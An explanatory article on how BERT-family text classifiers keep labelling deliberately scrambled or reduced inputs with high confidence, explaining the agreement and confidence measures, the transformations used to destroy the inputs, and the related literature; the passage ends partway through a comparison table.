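# Agreement and confidence as tests of how a text classifier responds to meaningless inputs

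## What does it mean to give a text classifier a meaningless input?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text, or a pair of texts, one label from a fixed set. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The classifier also returns a probability, which people commonly read as a measure of how much to trust the label.

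A classifier of this kind returns a label and a probability for any string, including one that no human reader could understand. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) defines two measures of how a classifier responds to such strings, agreement and confidence. The researchers took examples from standard datasets, deliberately corrupted the text, and compared the classifier's output before and after.

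### How a text becomes a set of probabilities

Suppose the classifier has N labels to choose from. It first calculates N scores from the text, one for each label, and a score can be any number, negative ones included. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. If the scores are z₁ to z_N, the probability of label i is

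$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. For three labels with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a classifier can produce the same output whether its scores are low for every label or high for every label. Softmax also reserves no probability for "none of these". It divides all the probability among the N labels, and one label comes out on top unless there is an exact tie. The output closest to "no idea" is the uniform distribution, which gives each label 1/N and requires all N scores to be equal.

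Equal scores are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which grows so fast that a small lead in score becomes a large lead in probability. They fed random noise to a network trained to recognise the ten handwritten digits. The predicted digit got an average probability of 91%, where a uniform distribution would have given it 10%. Other classifiers were less extreme. A simple sentiment classifier trained on amateur film reviews averaged about 63% on reviews from other collections, where the lowest possible value was 50%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those reviews were meaningful text, but they show that these models tend to be confident on unfamiliar input and that the formula alone does not explain this.

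### Three tasks and five datasets

Gupta and colleagues used five datasets covering three tasks. Four of the datasets come from GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled so that researchers could compare models on the same material.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). To build the SNLI dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment,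 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method to build MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers ten genres of American English, from government reports to telephone calls.

Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same meaning. QQP consists of pairs of questions from Quora. *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, by Joshua New, gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question with the same meaning in a different order. MRPC consists of 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) selected only pairs with at least three words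 in common, so even the pairs that are not paraphrases tend to look alike.

Sentiment classification is the simplest of the three tasks. The classifier labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. SST-2 is the two-label version of a dataset introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the dataset to study how the meaning of a sentence comes from its parts. They thought it linguistically implausible to ignore word order in a task about meaning.

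The datasets differ considerably in size and balance. The SNLI figures below come from Bowman and colleagues, and the rest come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

| Dataset | Task | Labels (N) | Training examples | Share of the commonest label in the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 3 | 550,152 | about a third |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | 3 | 392,702 | 35.5% |
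| QQP | Paraphrase detection | 2 | 363,846 | 63.2% |
| MRPC | Paraphrase detection | 2 | 3,668 | 68.4% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 2 | 67,349 | 50.9% |

As the last column shows, a program that ignored its input and always answered "paraphrase" would be right on about 68% of the MRPC validation pairs, while no fixed answer would be right on much more than a third of SNLI. Researchers still use some of these datasets. For example, *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes experiments on both MNLI and MRPC.

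### BERT and RoBERTa

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training used about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hides most of them and swaps a few for random ones, and the model learns to predict the originals from the surrounding text. It also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. For fine-tuning, developers add a single output layer that calculates the N scores, then adjust the whole model on labelled examples of one task. A pair of texts goes in as one sequence, with a special token marking the boundary.

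RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained better. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it for longer, used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage followed another. Gupta and colleagues ran their main experiments on the smaller of its two sizes, with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset. On ordinary examples, its accuracy ranged from 87% on MNLI to 94% on SST-2. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but at the time all eleven systems that scored better than humans on GLUE came from the BERT family, so the way these models handled nonsense seemed worth studying.

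These models accept any string as input. Devlin and colleagues use "sentence" to mean any stretch of contiguous text, even if it isn't a sentence in the linguistic sense. Liu and colleagues chose a vocabulary built from bytes, which can encode any text without an "unknown" token. A row of stray punctuation therefore goes through the same computation as a line from the Agatha Christie fiction used in MNLI.

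Fine-tuning does not give the classifier a way to reject meaningless inputs either. It minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 1, so training favours wide gaps between scores. Every training example also has a correct label, so the classifier is trained on hard examples but never on one for which all the labels are wrong. Bowman and colleagues even excluded from both training and evaluation the roughly 2% of double-checked pairs on which no three of five annotators agreed.

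### A hypothesis in alphabetical order

Gupta and colleagues open with a pair from MNLI. The premise is "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions." The hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." The hypothesis roughly restates the premise, so the right label is entailment, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa gives that label a probability of 0.99. They then sort the words of the hypothesis alphabetically, which produces "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". The model still predicts entailment, with a probability of 0.97.

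The drop is somewhat larger than it looks. The odds fell from 99 to 1 to about 32 to 1. If the other two labels split the remainder evenly, entailment's lead over each of them fell from roughly 5.3 points of score to 4.2, about a fifth. Softmax turned this change in the scores into a drop of only 0.02 in probability. Anyone who looks only at the label and the probability would have no reason to suspect that the text had been altered. This pair is not unusual, since the predicted label stayed the same in 79% of cases across MNLI when the hypothesis was sorted.

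Gupta and colleagues argue that pairing a premise with a jumble of words falls outside the task, so even "neutral" is the wrong label. The jumble neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, but they don't consider it a sentence at all, so it can't be a sentence unrelated to the premise. The way the datasets were built supports their view, because a neutral hypothesis was one that *might* be true given the premise, and a string that makes no claim cannot be true or false. Their view is harder to defend for paraphrase detection, where the question is whether two texts mean the same thing. If one of them means nothing, "no" seems like a good answer. Sentiment classification doesn't raise this difficulty, since a string with no meaning is neither praise nor complaint.

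In one sentiment example, RoBERTa labeled the review "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" as negative, with a probability of 0.9996. Gupta and colleagues then deleted the tokens that mattered least to the prediction, which left "a–n won do to franchise". RoBERTa still labeled it negative, with the same probability.

A meaningless input is one that a reader cannot understand, and an uninformative input is one that carries no information about the label. An input can be meaningless without being uninformative. The sorted hypothesis is meaningless as it stands, but it keeps all its words, and a patient reader who has the premise could guess the original. It may well still carry information about the label. The remains of the film review give a human reader far fewer clues.

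### When a stable prediction is a bad sign

Much research on the robustness of classifiers starts from the opposite concern, that a prediction will change when it should stay the same. Researchers make a small change to a text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and rightly count a changed prediction as a fault, since a faithful paraphrase of a film review has the same sentiment as the original. Other changes should alter the label in a predictable way. For example, adding "not" to a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

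Gupta and colleagues added destructive transformations, which are changes meant to leave the input with no correct label. Let f(x) be the correct label of an input x, and let x′ be the input after the change. When a change preserves the label, f(x′) = f(x), and the classifier's prediction should stay the same. When a change is destructive, f(x′) is undefined, and an unchanged prediction suggests that the classifier never depended on what the change destroyed. For example, if RoBERTa returns "entailment" both when the words are in their original order and when they are in alphabetical order, then word order did little to produce the label in either case, even though the task is supposed to test the understanding of sentences.

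There is no sharp line between the two sorts of change. One typing error preserves the label and a full shuffle is supposed to destroy it, but some texts in between would make sense to some readers and not to others. Legitimate inputs can also be untidy. One MNLI premise, from a telephone call, runs in part "well i guess that's true and it was somewhat melodious". Williams and colleagues found that an automatic parser recognised only 71% of the telephone premises as complete sentences, so a classifier that rejected everything ungrammatical would reject a good deal of ordinary speech. Masked-word pre-training also encourages tolerance, because it trains a model to repair damaged text. The training that helps a model cope with a missing word plausibly also helps it keep assigning labels when most of the sentence has gone.

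The practical worry is that a classifier can fail without anyone noticing. Texts reach a deployed classifier through scanners, speech recognisers, file converters and web forms, any of which can garble them. The classifier still returns a label in the usual format, which goes into the database with all the others, whereas a crash would at least draw attention to the problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a diagnostic model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor. A common safeguard is to send every prediction below some confidence threshold, say 0.9, to a person for review, but this would have missed the alphabetical hypothesis, which scored 0.97.

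Labeling damaged text does harm when the text no longer supports any label but the classifier's output looks normal. If a file converter jumbles the words of a review and the classifier still returns the label that the intact review deserved, the company using the classifier loses nothing.

Two numbers summarise this behaviour over a dataset. Agreement is the share of examples whose predicted label is the same before and after the destructive transformation. Confidence is the probability of the predicted label, averaged over the transformed examples. Gupta and colleagues proposed that a reliable model should show agreement no better than random and confidence close to 1/N, where N is the number of labels. A classifier can pass one test and fail the other. If it labelled every transformed SNLI hypothesis "neutral" with a probability of 0.99, its agreement would be only about a third, but its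 confidence would be 0.99, far above the 1/3 expected for three labels.

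## How are the inputs made, and how are agreement and confidence calculated?

Gupta and colleagues use destructive transformations to turn a valid input x into a string x′ whose correct label, f(x′), is undefined. Nobody can write f as a formula, so dataset builders approximate it by asking annotators for labels. The classifier, m, is a different function and still returns a label for x′.

Accuracy compares the classifier's prediction m(x) with the correct label f(x), but a transformed input x′ has no correct label. Gupta and colleagues therefore compare m(x′) with m(x), which requires no correct labels.

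No program can check that f(x′) is undefined, because that depends on whether a reader can make sense of the string. The researchers wrote nine simple procedures that they expected to make f(x′) undefined, then had crowd workers judge the results. Such procedures can fail on short texts. Reversing "Dogs chase cats" gives "cats chase Dogs", a valid English sentence with its own correct label. Two other teams that scrambled word order set a minimum length. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled only sentences of more than three tokens, and Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, dropped examples with sentences of fewer than six.

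### Changing the order of the words

Sort puts the words of a text in alphabetical order, and Reverse puts them in order from last to first. Shuffle puts them in random order, reshuffling until no bigram (pair of neighbouring words) from the original is left. All three keep every word and leave the final punctuation mark in place. In the inference datasets, they change the hypothesis but not the premise.

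The condition on bigrams makes Shuffle stricter than it sounds. Sort has no such condition, so neighbouring words can stay together. The alphabetical hypothesis from MNLI quoted earlier still contains "certain distinctions" and "imperative in", two of the ten neighbouring pairs in the original sentence. Sinha and colleagues required that no word keep its original position, but two neighbours can still move together as a pair. Pham and colleagues also shuffled blocks of two or three words. One of their examples turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?", which a reader can put back in order fairly easily. Inputs described as "shuffled" can therefore differ considerably in how much the original sentence has been disrupted.

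CopySort applies only to pairs of texts. It replaces one text with a copy of the other, with the words sorted alphabetically. For the MNLI pair about reviewing history, the new hypothesis would be "crucial distinctions history important in it's make reviewing some this to". The two texts then contain the same words.

### Removing and replacing words

Drop, Repeat, Replace and CopyOne begin by ranking the tokens according to how much they matter to the classifier's prediction. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding, t. The gradient, g, records how fast the classifier's output changes as each of those numbers changes. The importance score is the dot product of the two:

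$$\text{score}(t) = t \cdot g = \sum_k t_k\, g_k$$

If the output were a linear function of the embedding, t · g would be exactly the change caused by setting the whole embedding to zero. These models are far from linear, so the score only estimates the effect of erasing the token. Computing it for every token takes just one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Gupta and colleagues alter the 50% of tokens with the lowest importance scores in three ways. Drop deletes them, Repeat replaces them with copies of the most important tokens, and Replace swaps them for random tokens. CopyOne, which again needs a pair of texts, replaces the whole of one text with the most important token from the other.

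Sort produces the same string for every classifier, but Drop may produce different strings because it uses the gradients of a particular classifier. If BERT and RoBERTa differ in agreement under Drop, part of the difference may therefore come from the strings rather than from how the models respond to them.

### Translating into a label

The last of the nine, PBSMT, is named after phrase-based statistical machine translation, an older method of automatic translation. Such a system learns from pairs of texts which short phrases in one tend to accompany which phrases in the other, then joins the most likely phrases to produce a translation. Gupta and colleagues train it on examples with a single label. When trained only on entailment pairs, with the premise as the source and the hypothesis as the target, it learns to turn a premise into wording that tends to go with entailment.

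PBSMT usually produces gibberish, but it builds it from phrases typical of one label. These inputs were meant to expose statistical biases that a classifier had learned from its training data. They are the clearest case of inputs that may be meaningless but still informative, so a classifier that labels them confidently could be making good use of the evidence in them.

The table shows one MNLI sentence under six of the transformations. The Sort, Replace and PBSMT rows come from a conference poster by Gupta and colleagues, which labels the Replace example only "gradient based". The other rows follow from the rules, assuming Drop would delete the same tokens that Replace overwrote.

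| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The men are experts when it comes to electronics . |
| Sort | are comes electronics experts it men the to when . |
| Reverse | electronics to comes it when experts are men The . |
| Shuffle | comes men electronics when The it are to experts . |
| Drop | The are comes to . |
| Replace | the best are ora suit can comes to beans . |
| PBSMT | two men are looking at in computer park . |

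Replace overwrote five of the ten tokens ("men", "experts", "when", "it" and "electronics") and kept "the", "are", "comes", "to" and the full stop. A human editor asked to cut the sentence by half would surely have done the opposite. Either the classifier's prediction depended on words that no reader would pick, or the gradient score is a poor guide to which words mattered. One example isn't enough to tell which.

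### The two formulas

Take n examples x₁ to x_n and their transformed versions x₁′ to x_n′. Let m(x) be the label the classifier predicts for x, and p(y | x) the probability it gives to label y. Then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[m(x_i') = m(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_y\, p(y \mid x_i')$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the first formula counts the labels that stayed the same and divides by n.

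This invented example has five inference pairs, where E stands for entailment, N for neutral and C for contradiction. The last column is used only in the later comparison with accuracy.

| Pair | Predicted before | Predicted after | Probability after | Same label? | Correct label of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | 0.97 | yes | E |
| 2 | E | N | 0.60 | no | N |
| 3 | N | N | 0.90 | yes | N |
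| 4 | C | E | 0.95 | no | C |
| 5 | C | C | 0.88 | yes | C |

Three of the five labels stayed the same, so agreement is 60%. The probabilities add up to 4.30, so confidence is 0.86.

Pair 4 shows why Gupta and colleagues report both agreement and confidence. The label changed, which lowers agreement and looks like the right response to a ruined input. But the classifier gave the new label a probability of 0.95, so there is little sign that it detected the damage. Confidence includes this 0.95 because it uses the label predicted *after* the transformation. The probability of the original label, contradiction, can be at most 0.05 here, so a measure that followed the original label would drop sharply.

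An average also does not show how the probabilities are spread. Five outputs of 0.86 have the same mean as three outputs of 1.00 and two of 0.65. If a company has a person review every prediction below 0.9, that person would review all five outputs in the first set but only two in the second.

### Why copied texts need a default label

Agreement makes sense when x′ is a damaged version of x. It makes less sense for CopySort and CopyOne, because they discard one of the two texts. If the original pair was a contradiction, the premise contradicted a hypothesis that is no longer in the input. We have no reason to expect the classifier to predict contradiction again, and we learn little if it does.

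Gupta and colleagues therefore score these two transformations by comparing each prediction with a default label, fixed in advance, instead of with the original prediction. If the default were entailment and the five predictions in the table had come from CopySort inputs, the score would be 40%, because two of the five are entailment.

The result measures how often the classifier gives one particular answer to texts with the same words, or to a text paired with a single word from it. A high score for CopySort with entailment as the default would suggest that the classifier treats shared words as proof of entailment. But the result doesn't measure the share of predictions that stayed the same, so averaging it with the scores for Sort, Reverse and Shuffle mixes two quantities. CopyOne's score of 100% on MRPC means only that every transformed pair got the default label, and a program that always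 printed that label would score the same.

### Agreement and accuracy on transformed inputs

Some studies keep the original correct label and count how often the classifier still predicts it after the transformation. This is accuracy on transformed inputs, which is easy to confuse with agreement. In the invented example, the classifier gets four of the five original pairs right, all but pair 2. After the transformation, it gets all but pair 4 right. Accuracy is 80% both times, which might suggest that nothing changed, but agreement is 60% because the predictions for pairs 2 and 4 changed.

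Gains like the one on pair 2 do happen. Sinha and colleagues made 100 scrambled versions of each MNLI pair, reordering both premise and hypothesis, and compared the predictions with the correct label of the intact pair. The larger RoBERTa model classified 90.6% of the intact pairs correctly. For 98.7% of pairs, it gave at least one scrambled version the correct label, so these must include many pairs that it misclassified when intact. The 98.7% is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem, because a classifier guessing at random among three labels would almost never be wrong 100 times in a row.

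Sinha and colleagues also split the pairs by whether the model had labelled the original correctly. For each group, they calculated the average share of scrambled versions that got the correct label. A classifier that ignored word order would give every scrambled version the same label as the original, so its agreement would be 100% in both groups. Its average share of correct labels would be 100% for pairs it originally got right and 0% for pairs it got wrong.

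Pham and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by keeping only the examples that the classifier had labelled correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and a label stayed correct only if it stayed the same, so accuracy and agreement were equal. The researchers then removed examples at random until the two labels had the same number. The resulting set leaves out about a third of the original data, including every example the classifier mislabelled.

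For meaningless inputs, agreement is a more natural measure than accuracy. If f(x′) is undefined, any "correct" label for x′ comes from a different text, so it is odd to call a prediction on x′ accurate. Agreement measures only whether the classifier's prediction changed.

### Other ways to measure confidence

Confidence, as defined above, uses the largest probability and ignores how the rest is divided. Yona, Feder and Laish (2022), in *Useful Confidence Measures*, compare it with three alternatives: two kinds of margin, and entropy. The simpler margin, the one meant by "margin" below, is the largest probability minus the second largest. The other subtracts the average of the second and third largest. Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

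$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log N, when the distribution is uniform. Dividing by log N gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score that rises with confidence. (Yona and colleagues print the normalised entropy itself as the score, which would make a uniform output the most confident of all, so they must mean one minus it.)

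The choice can reverse a ranking. The first two rows below are an example from *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026). The predicted label is the same both times.

| Probabilities | Largest | Margin | 1 − normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

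The first output is more confident by largest probability and by entropy, but the second is more confident by margin because its runner-up is further behind. Yona and colleagues give a ten-label example in which the largest probability is 0.9 in both outputs. In one, a single label has the remaining 0.1, and in the other, the nine remaining labels share it equally. They suggest that the output with the single runner-up deserves higher confidence because the classifier has narrowed the choice to two labels. That output has the higher entropy-based confidence (0.86 against 0.76) but the smaller margin (0.80 against 0.89).

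For a meaningless input, the measure should show how far the output is from uniform. The margin has a serious defect here because it is 0 whenever the top two labels tie, as in the third row, even if the classifier has ruled out the remaining label. The largest probability avoids this problem. Because the N probabilities add up to 1, the largest can be 1/N only if they all are. Entropy identifies the uniform distribution just as reliably, and Gupta and colleagues lose little by leaving it to a footnote.

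With two labels, as in QQP, MRPC and SST-2, the choice of measure matters even less. If the larger probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1, and entropy falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so all three measures put individual outputs in the same order. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives an approximate formula for two-label entropy, log 2 minus half the squared margin. The formula is very accurate near the uniform distribution but poor near certainty. At p = 0.99, it gives about 0.21, while the true value is 0.06.

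Average confidence and average entropy could rank two classifiers differently, even on a two-label task. If one classifier gives outputs of 0.99 and 0.51 and another gives 0.75 twice, they have the same average confidence and therefore the same average margin, but the first classifier's average entropy is a third lower.

Yona and colleagues found a practical advantage for entropy. They trained a small variant of BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, tested it on reviews by people who were not in the training data, and compared each measure with the model's accuracy. With standard training, the average gap was 10.7 percentage points for the largest probability and 2.7 for entropy. However, this comparison uses the reviews' real ratings to measure accuracy, so it can't be made for inputs with no correct label.

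### Input reduction

The nine transformations damage the text and then check whether the label survived. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, worked the other way round. Their procedure, input reduction, keeps the prediction fixed and removes as much text as it can:

1. Run the model on the full input and note its prediction y.
2. Calculate the importance of each remaining word.
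3. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is still y, go back to step 2. If it has changed, restore the word and stop.

The importance of word x_i is the fall in the probability of y when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here x₋ᵢ is the input without the word. Calculating a word's importance exactly takes one run of the model for every word, so Feng and colleagues used the product of embedding and gradient, and found that it picked the same words for removal. To find the shortest possible result, they also ran a beam search, which keeps up to five partly reduced versions at a time and does not always delete the least important word. The procedure is now easy to repeat because TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, includes a ready-made greedy version.

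Input reduction removed words from SNLI hypotheses and from questions in two other datasets, SQuAD and VQA. In SQuAD the model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph, and in VQA it answers a question about a picture. The paragraph or picture stayed intact. One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model correctly selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", the model selected the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5.

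Another SQuAD example shows the process word by word. The paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed is "Broncos". After that, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model keeps choosing the Broncos' practice ground. Its confidence in the start and end of the answer is still near 0.9 when the question has been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" It falls to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" is removed. The model evidently used "Where", which restricts the answer to places, so it wasn't simply ignoring the question.

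Agreement is uninformative here because the procedure rejects every deletion that changes the prediction, which guarantees 100% agreement. Confidence can still be informative, since nothing forces it to stay at 0.9, but it is not a neutral measure. At each step the procedure deletes a word whose absence should harm the prediction least, so it searches for fragments on which the model remains confident. Drop, by contrast, ranks the tokens once and deletes half of them, even if this changes the label.

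Agreement becomes informative again when a different model classifies the fragments, because they weren't selected to suit that model. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI hypotheses for each label to a second model with another design, and it made the same prediction in 81.3% of cases.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments still supported an answer. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the fragments to another. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where the F1 score measures overlap with the right passage.

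| Task | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

In a separate test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and one made by removing the same number of words at random. They chose the two versions about equally often for SQuAD and SNLI, and chose the input reduction version 61.6% of the time for VQA.

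Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label, but the SNLI figures are not quite consistent with this. Workers who learned nothing from the fragments might still favour some answers, for instance by choosing "contradiction" whenever they were puzzled. Their accuracy for each label would then equal the rate at which they gave that answer, so the three accuracies would add up to about 100%. The actual accuracies add up to 141%, an average of 47%, compared with 33% for guessing and 69% on the original inputs. The reduced inputs had therefore lost most of the information but kept some.

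The models in that study were older than BERT. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the procedure with BERT and XLNet, another pre-trained model, and found similar results. BERT's reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 tokens, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. The most common result, at 40%, was an empty question, where the paragraph alone was enough to produce the answer.

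Longpre and colleagues also gave 100 questions to people, who matched the right answer exactly 82% of the time with the original question, 32% with BERT's reduced version and 17% with a question shortened at random to the same length. They describe the advantage over random shortening as slight, though the exact-match rate nearly doubled. They doubt that overconfidence explains the reduced questions. When they trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of reduced questions overlapped by 57%, against 14% for random shortening, which suggests that the remaining words were not arbitrary.

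Input reduction holds the output constant, so the amount of text it can remove is also a result. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies this idea to much larger language models. It shortens few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples before the real task, for as long as the substance of the output stays the same. The average prompt lost 65.3% of its characters. Prompts could be cut by 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only by 51.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

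## What should a reliable classifier do when the input says nothing about the label?

Gupta and colleagues say that if a transformation has truly destroyed the input, a reliable model "will pick one of the labels at random" and have little confidence in it. Their two targets, random agreement and confidence near 1/N, follow from this.

An appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an earlier study of image classifiers, recommends a nearly uniform output for "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would not put in any of the categories. It also mentions an older remedy, which is to add an extra output for rubbish inputs.

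### What "random" can mean for a deterministic classifier

A fine-tuned classifier is normally deterministic, so it gives the same scores and label whenever it receives the same string and can't literally pick a label at random. Its labels on meaningless inputs need not look random either. The 2014 appendix reports a test in which a classifier of handwritten digits received 10,000 images of pure noise and gave one digit more than half of the probability in 98% of cases. Of these errors, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s, whereas choosing digits uniformly at random would have produced about 10% of each.

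"Random" must therefore describe the relation between two lists of labels, the original predictions and the predictions on the ruined inputs. The lists are unrelated if knowing the original label doesn't help anyone guess the new one. For every pair of labels a and b,

$$P\big(m(x)=a,\ m(x')=b\big) = P\big(m(x)=a\big)\,P\big(m(x')=b\big)$$

A classifier that answers "neutral" to every ruined input meets this condition, although nothing about its behaviour is random.

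Real random draws would be worse, because a company that ran the same file through the classifier twice would get two different sets of labels. Random draws also give poor probabilities. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a fair die, for which a good forecaster gives each face a probability of one sixth rather than naming a face at random. The paper proves that, under a convex measure of error, averaging a set of random predictions never increases the expected error. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is such a measure. Suppose a classifier with two labels tosses a coin and gives the winning label a probability of 0.99. Its expected log loss is 2.31. Giving each label the average probability, 0.5, would reduce the loss to 0.69.

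If the output is exactly uniform, all the labels tie, and software commonly returns the first label in the list. A classifier whose confidence is ideal by Gupta and colleagues' standard could then give every ruined input the same label. Something close to this seems to have happened when Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled inference pairs. The share of pairs for which at least one scrambled version got the correct label fell from 98.4% to 32.8% on MNLI, and ended between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven of their test sets. Random guessing would have kept the share near 100%, whereas always giving the same label would produce a share of one third with three balanced labels.

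A score of 0 isn't a sensible goal, because a classifier would need information about the correct label to avoid it every time. Sinha and colleagues, however, remark that no model got close to 0 and suggest looking for better methods.

### Neutral, undecided or unchanged

Sinha and colleagues start from the view, common in formal semantics, that understanding a sentence means knowing the conditions under which it would be true. A thoroughly scrambled sentence has no such conditions, so they consider inference "technically undefined" for it. They then describe three ways a model might respond.

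Model A treats the scrambled sentence as meaningless and labels every such pair "neutral". Model B treats it as meaningful but cannot determine the meaning, so it gives each label equal probability. Model C treats it as if it were intact and returns the same label as before the scrambling. A "bag-of-words" classifier, which records the words in a sentence but not their order, would behave like Model C. The real models that Sinha and colleagues tested came closest to Model C but did not match it exactly.

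Gupta and colleagues object that a jumble isn't a sentence, so it can't be a neutral one. This counts against Model A, which labels jumbles "neutral". In practice, someone reading those labels in a database also couldn't tell that some of the texts were broken. But the "neutral" label does no harm if a program acts only on entailments.

Gupta and colleagues' objection is weaker for other sets of labels. RTE, another inference dataset in GLUE, merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". That label is true of anything the premise doesn't entail, including jumbles.

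Model B produces the output that Gupta and colleagues recommend, but it does so because it fails to unscramble the sentence, whereas they think there is nothing left to understand. The difference matters if a model can unscramble some sentences, because it should then be confident about those, and its agreement should rise above chance.

Gupta and colleagues count Model C's behaviour as a failure, though it isn't always unreasonable. For example, Pham and colleagues shuffled a film review into "'s thrilling film are performances the", and RoBERTa still labelled it positive with a probability of 1.00. That probability is surely too high, but most people would also call it positive.

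### The case for rejection

Pham and colleagues expect a system that truly understands language to choose a "reject" option when it receives a shuffled sentence, and to perform at chance only if it has no such option. They count the negative label as the reject option in every two-label task they studied except sentiment. In QQP, for example, a classifier can reject a shuffled question by answering "not duplicate".

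Some meaningless inputs do have a correct label. The clearest case is CoLA, a GLUE task that asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, because the correct label for a shuffled sentence is almost always "unacceptable". Pham and colleagues shuffled equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The classifiers labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which left 50.7% of the predictions unchanged, and their average confidence was 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.93 for intact sentences. By Gupta and colleagues' standard, this agreement is almost ideal but this confidence is far too high. Yet the classifiers were right to be confident, since it makes sense to require low confidence only when no label fits the input.

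A negative label is a poor reject option in other tasks, because valid inputs receive it too. Someone who reads "not duplicate" can't tell whether the two questions differ or one of them is garbled. An extra label, "invalid", solves this problem. It also separates meaningless inputs from ambiguous ones, which a uniform output does not. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot might deserve 0.5 for each sentiment, and a row of stray punctuation gets the same output under the uniform target. A company would want a person to read the review, but the sender to resubmit the text that came through as punctuation.

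The table shows how the four responses would score on an inference task with balanced labels.

| Response to a ruined input | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: always "neutral" | about 1/3 | anything from 1/3 to 1 |
| Model B: equal probabilities | about 1/3 | 1/3 |
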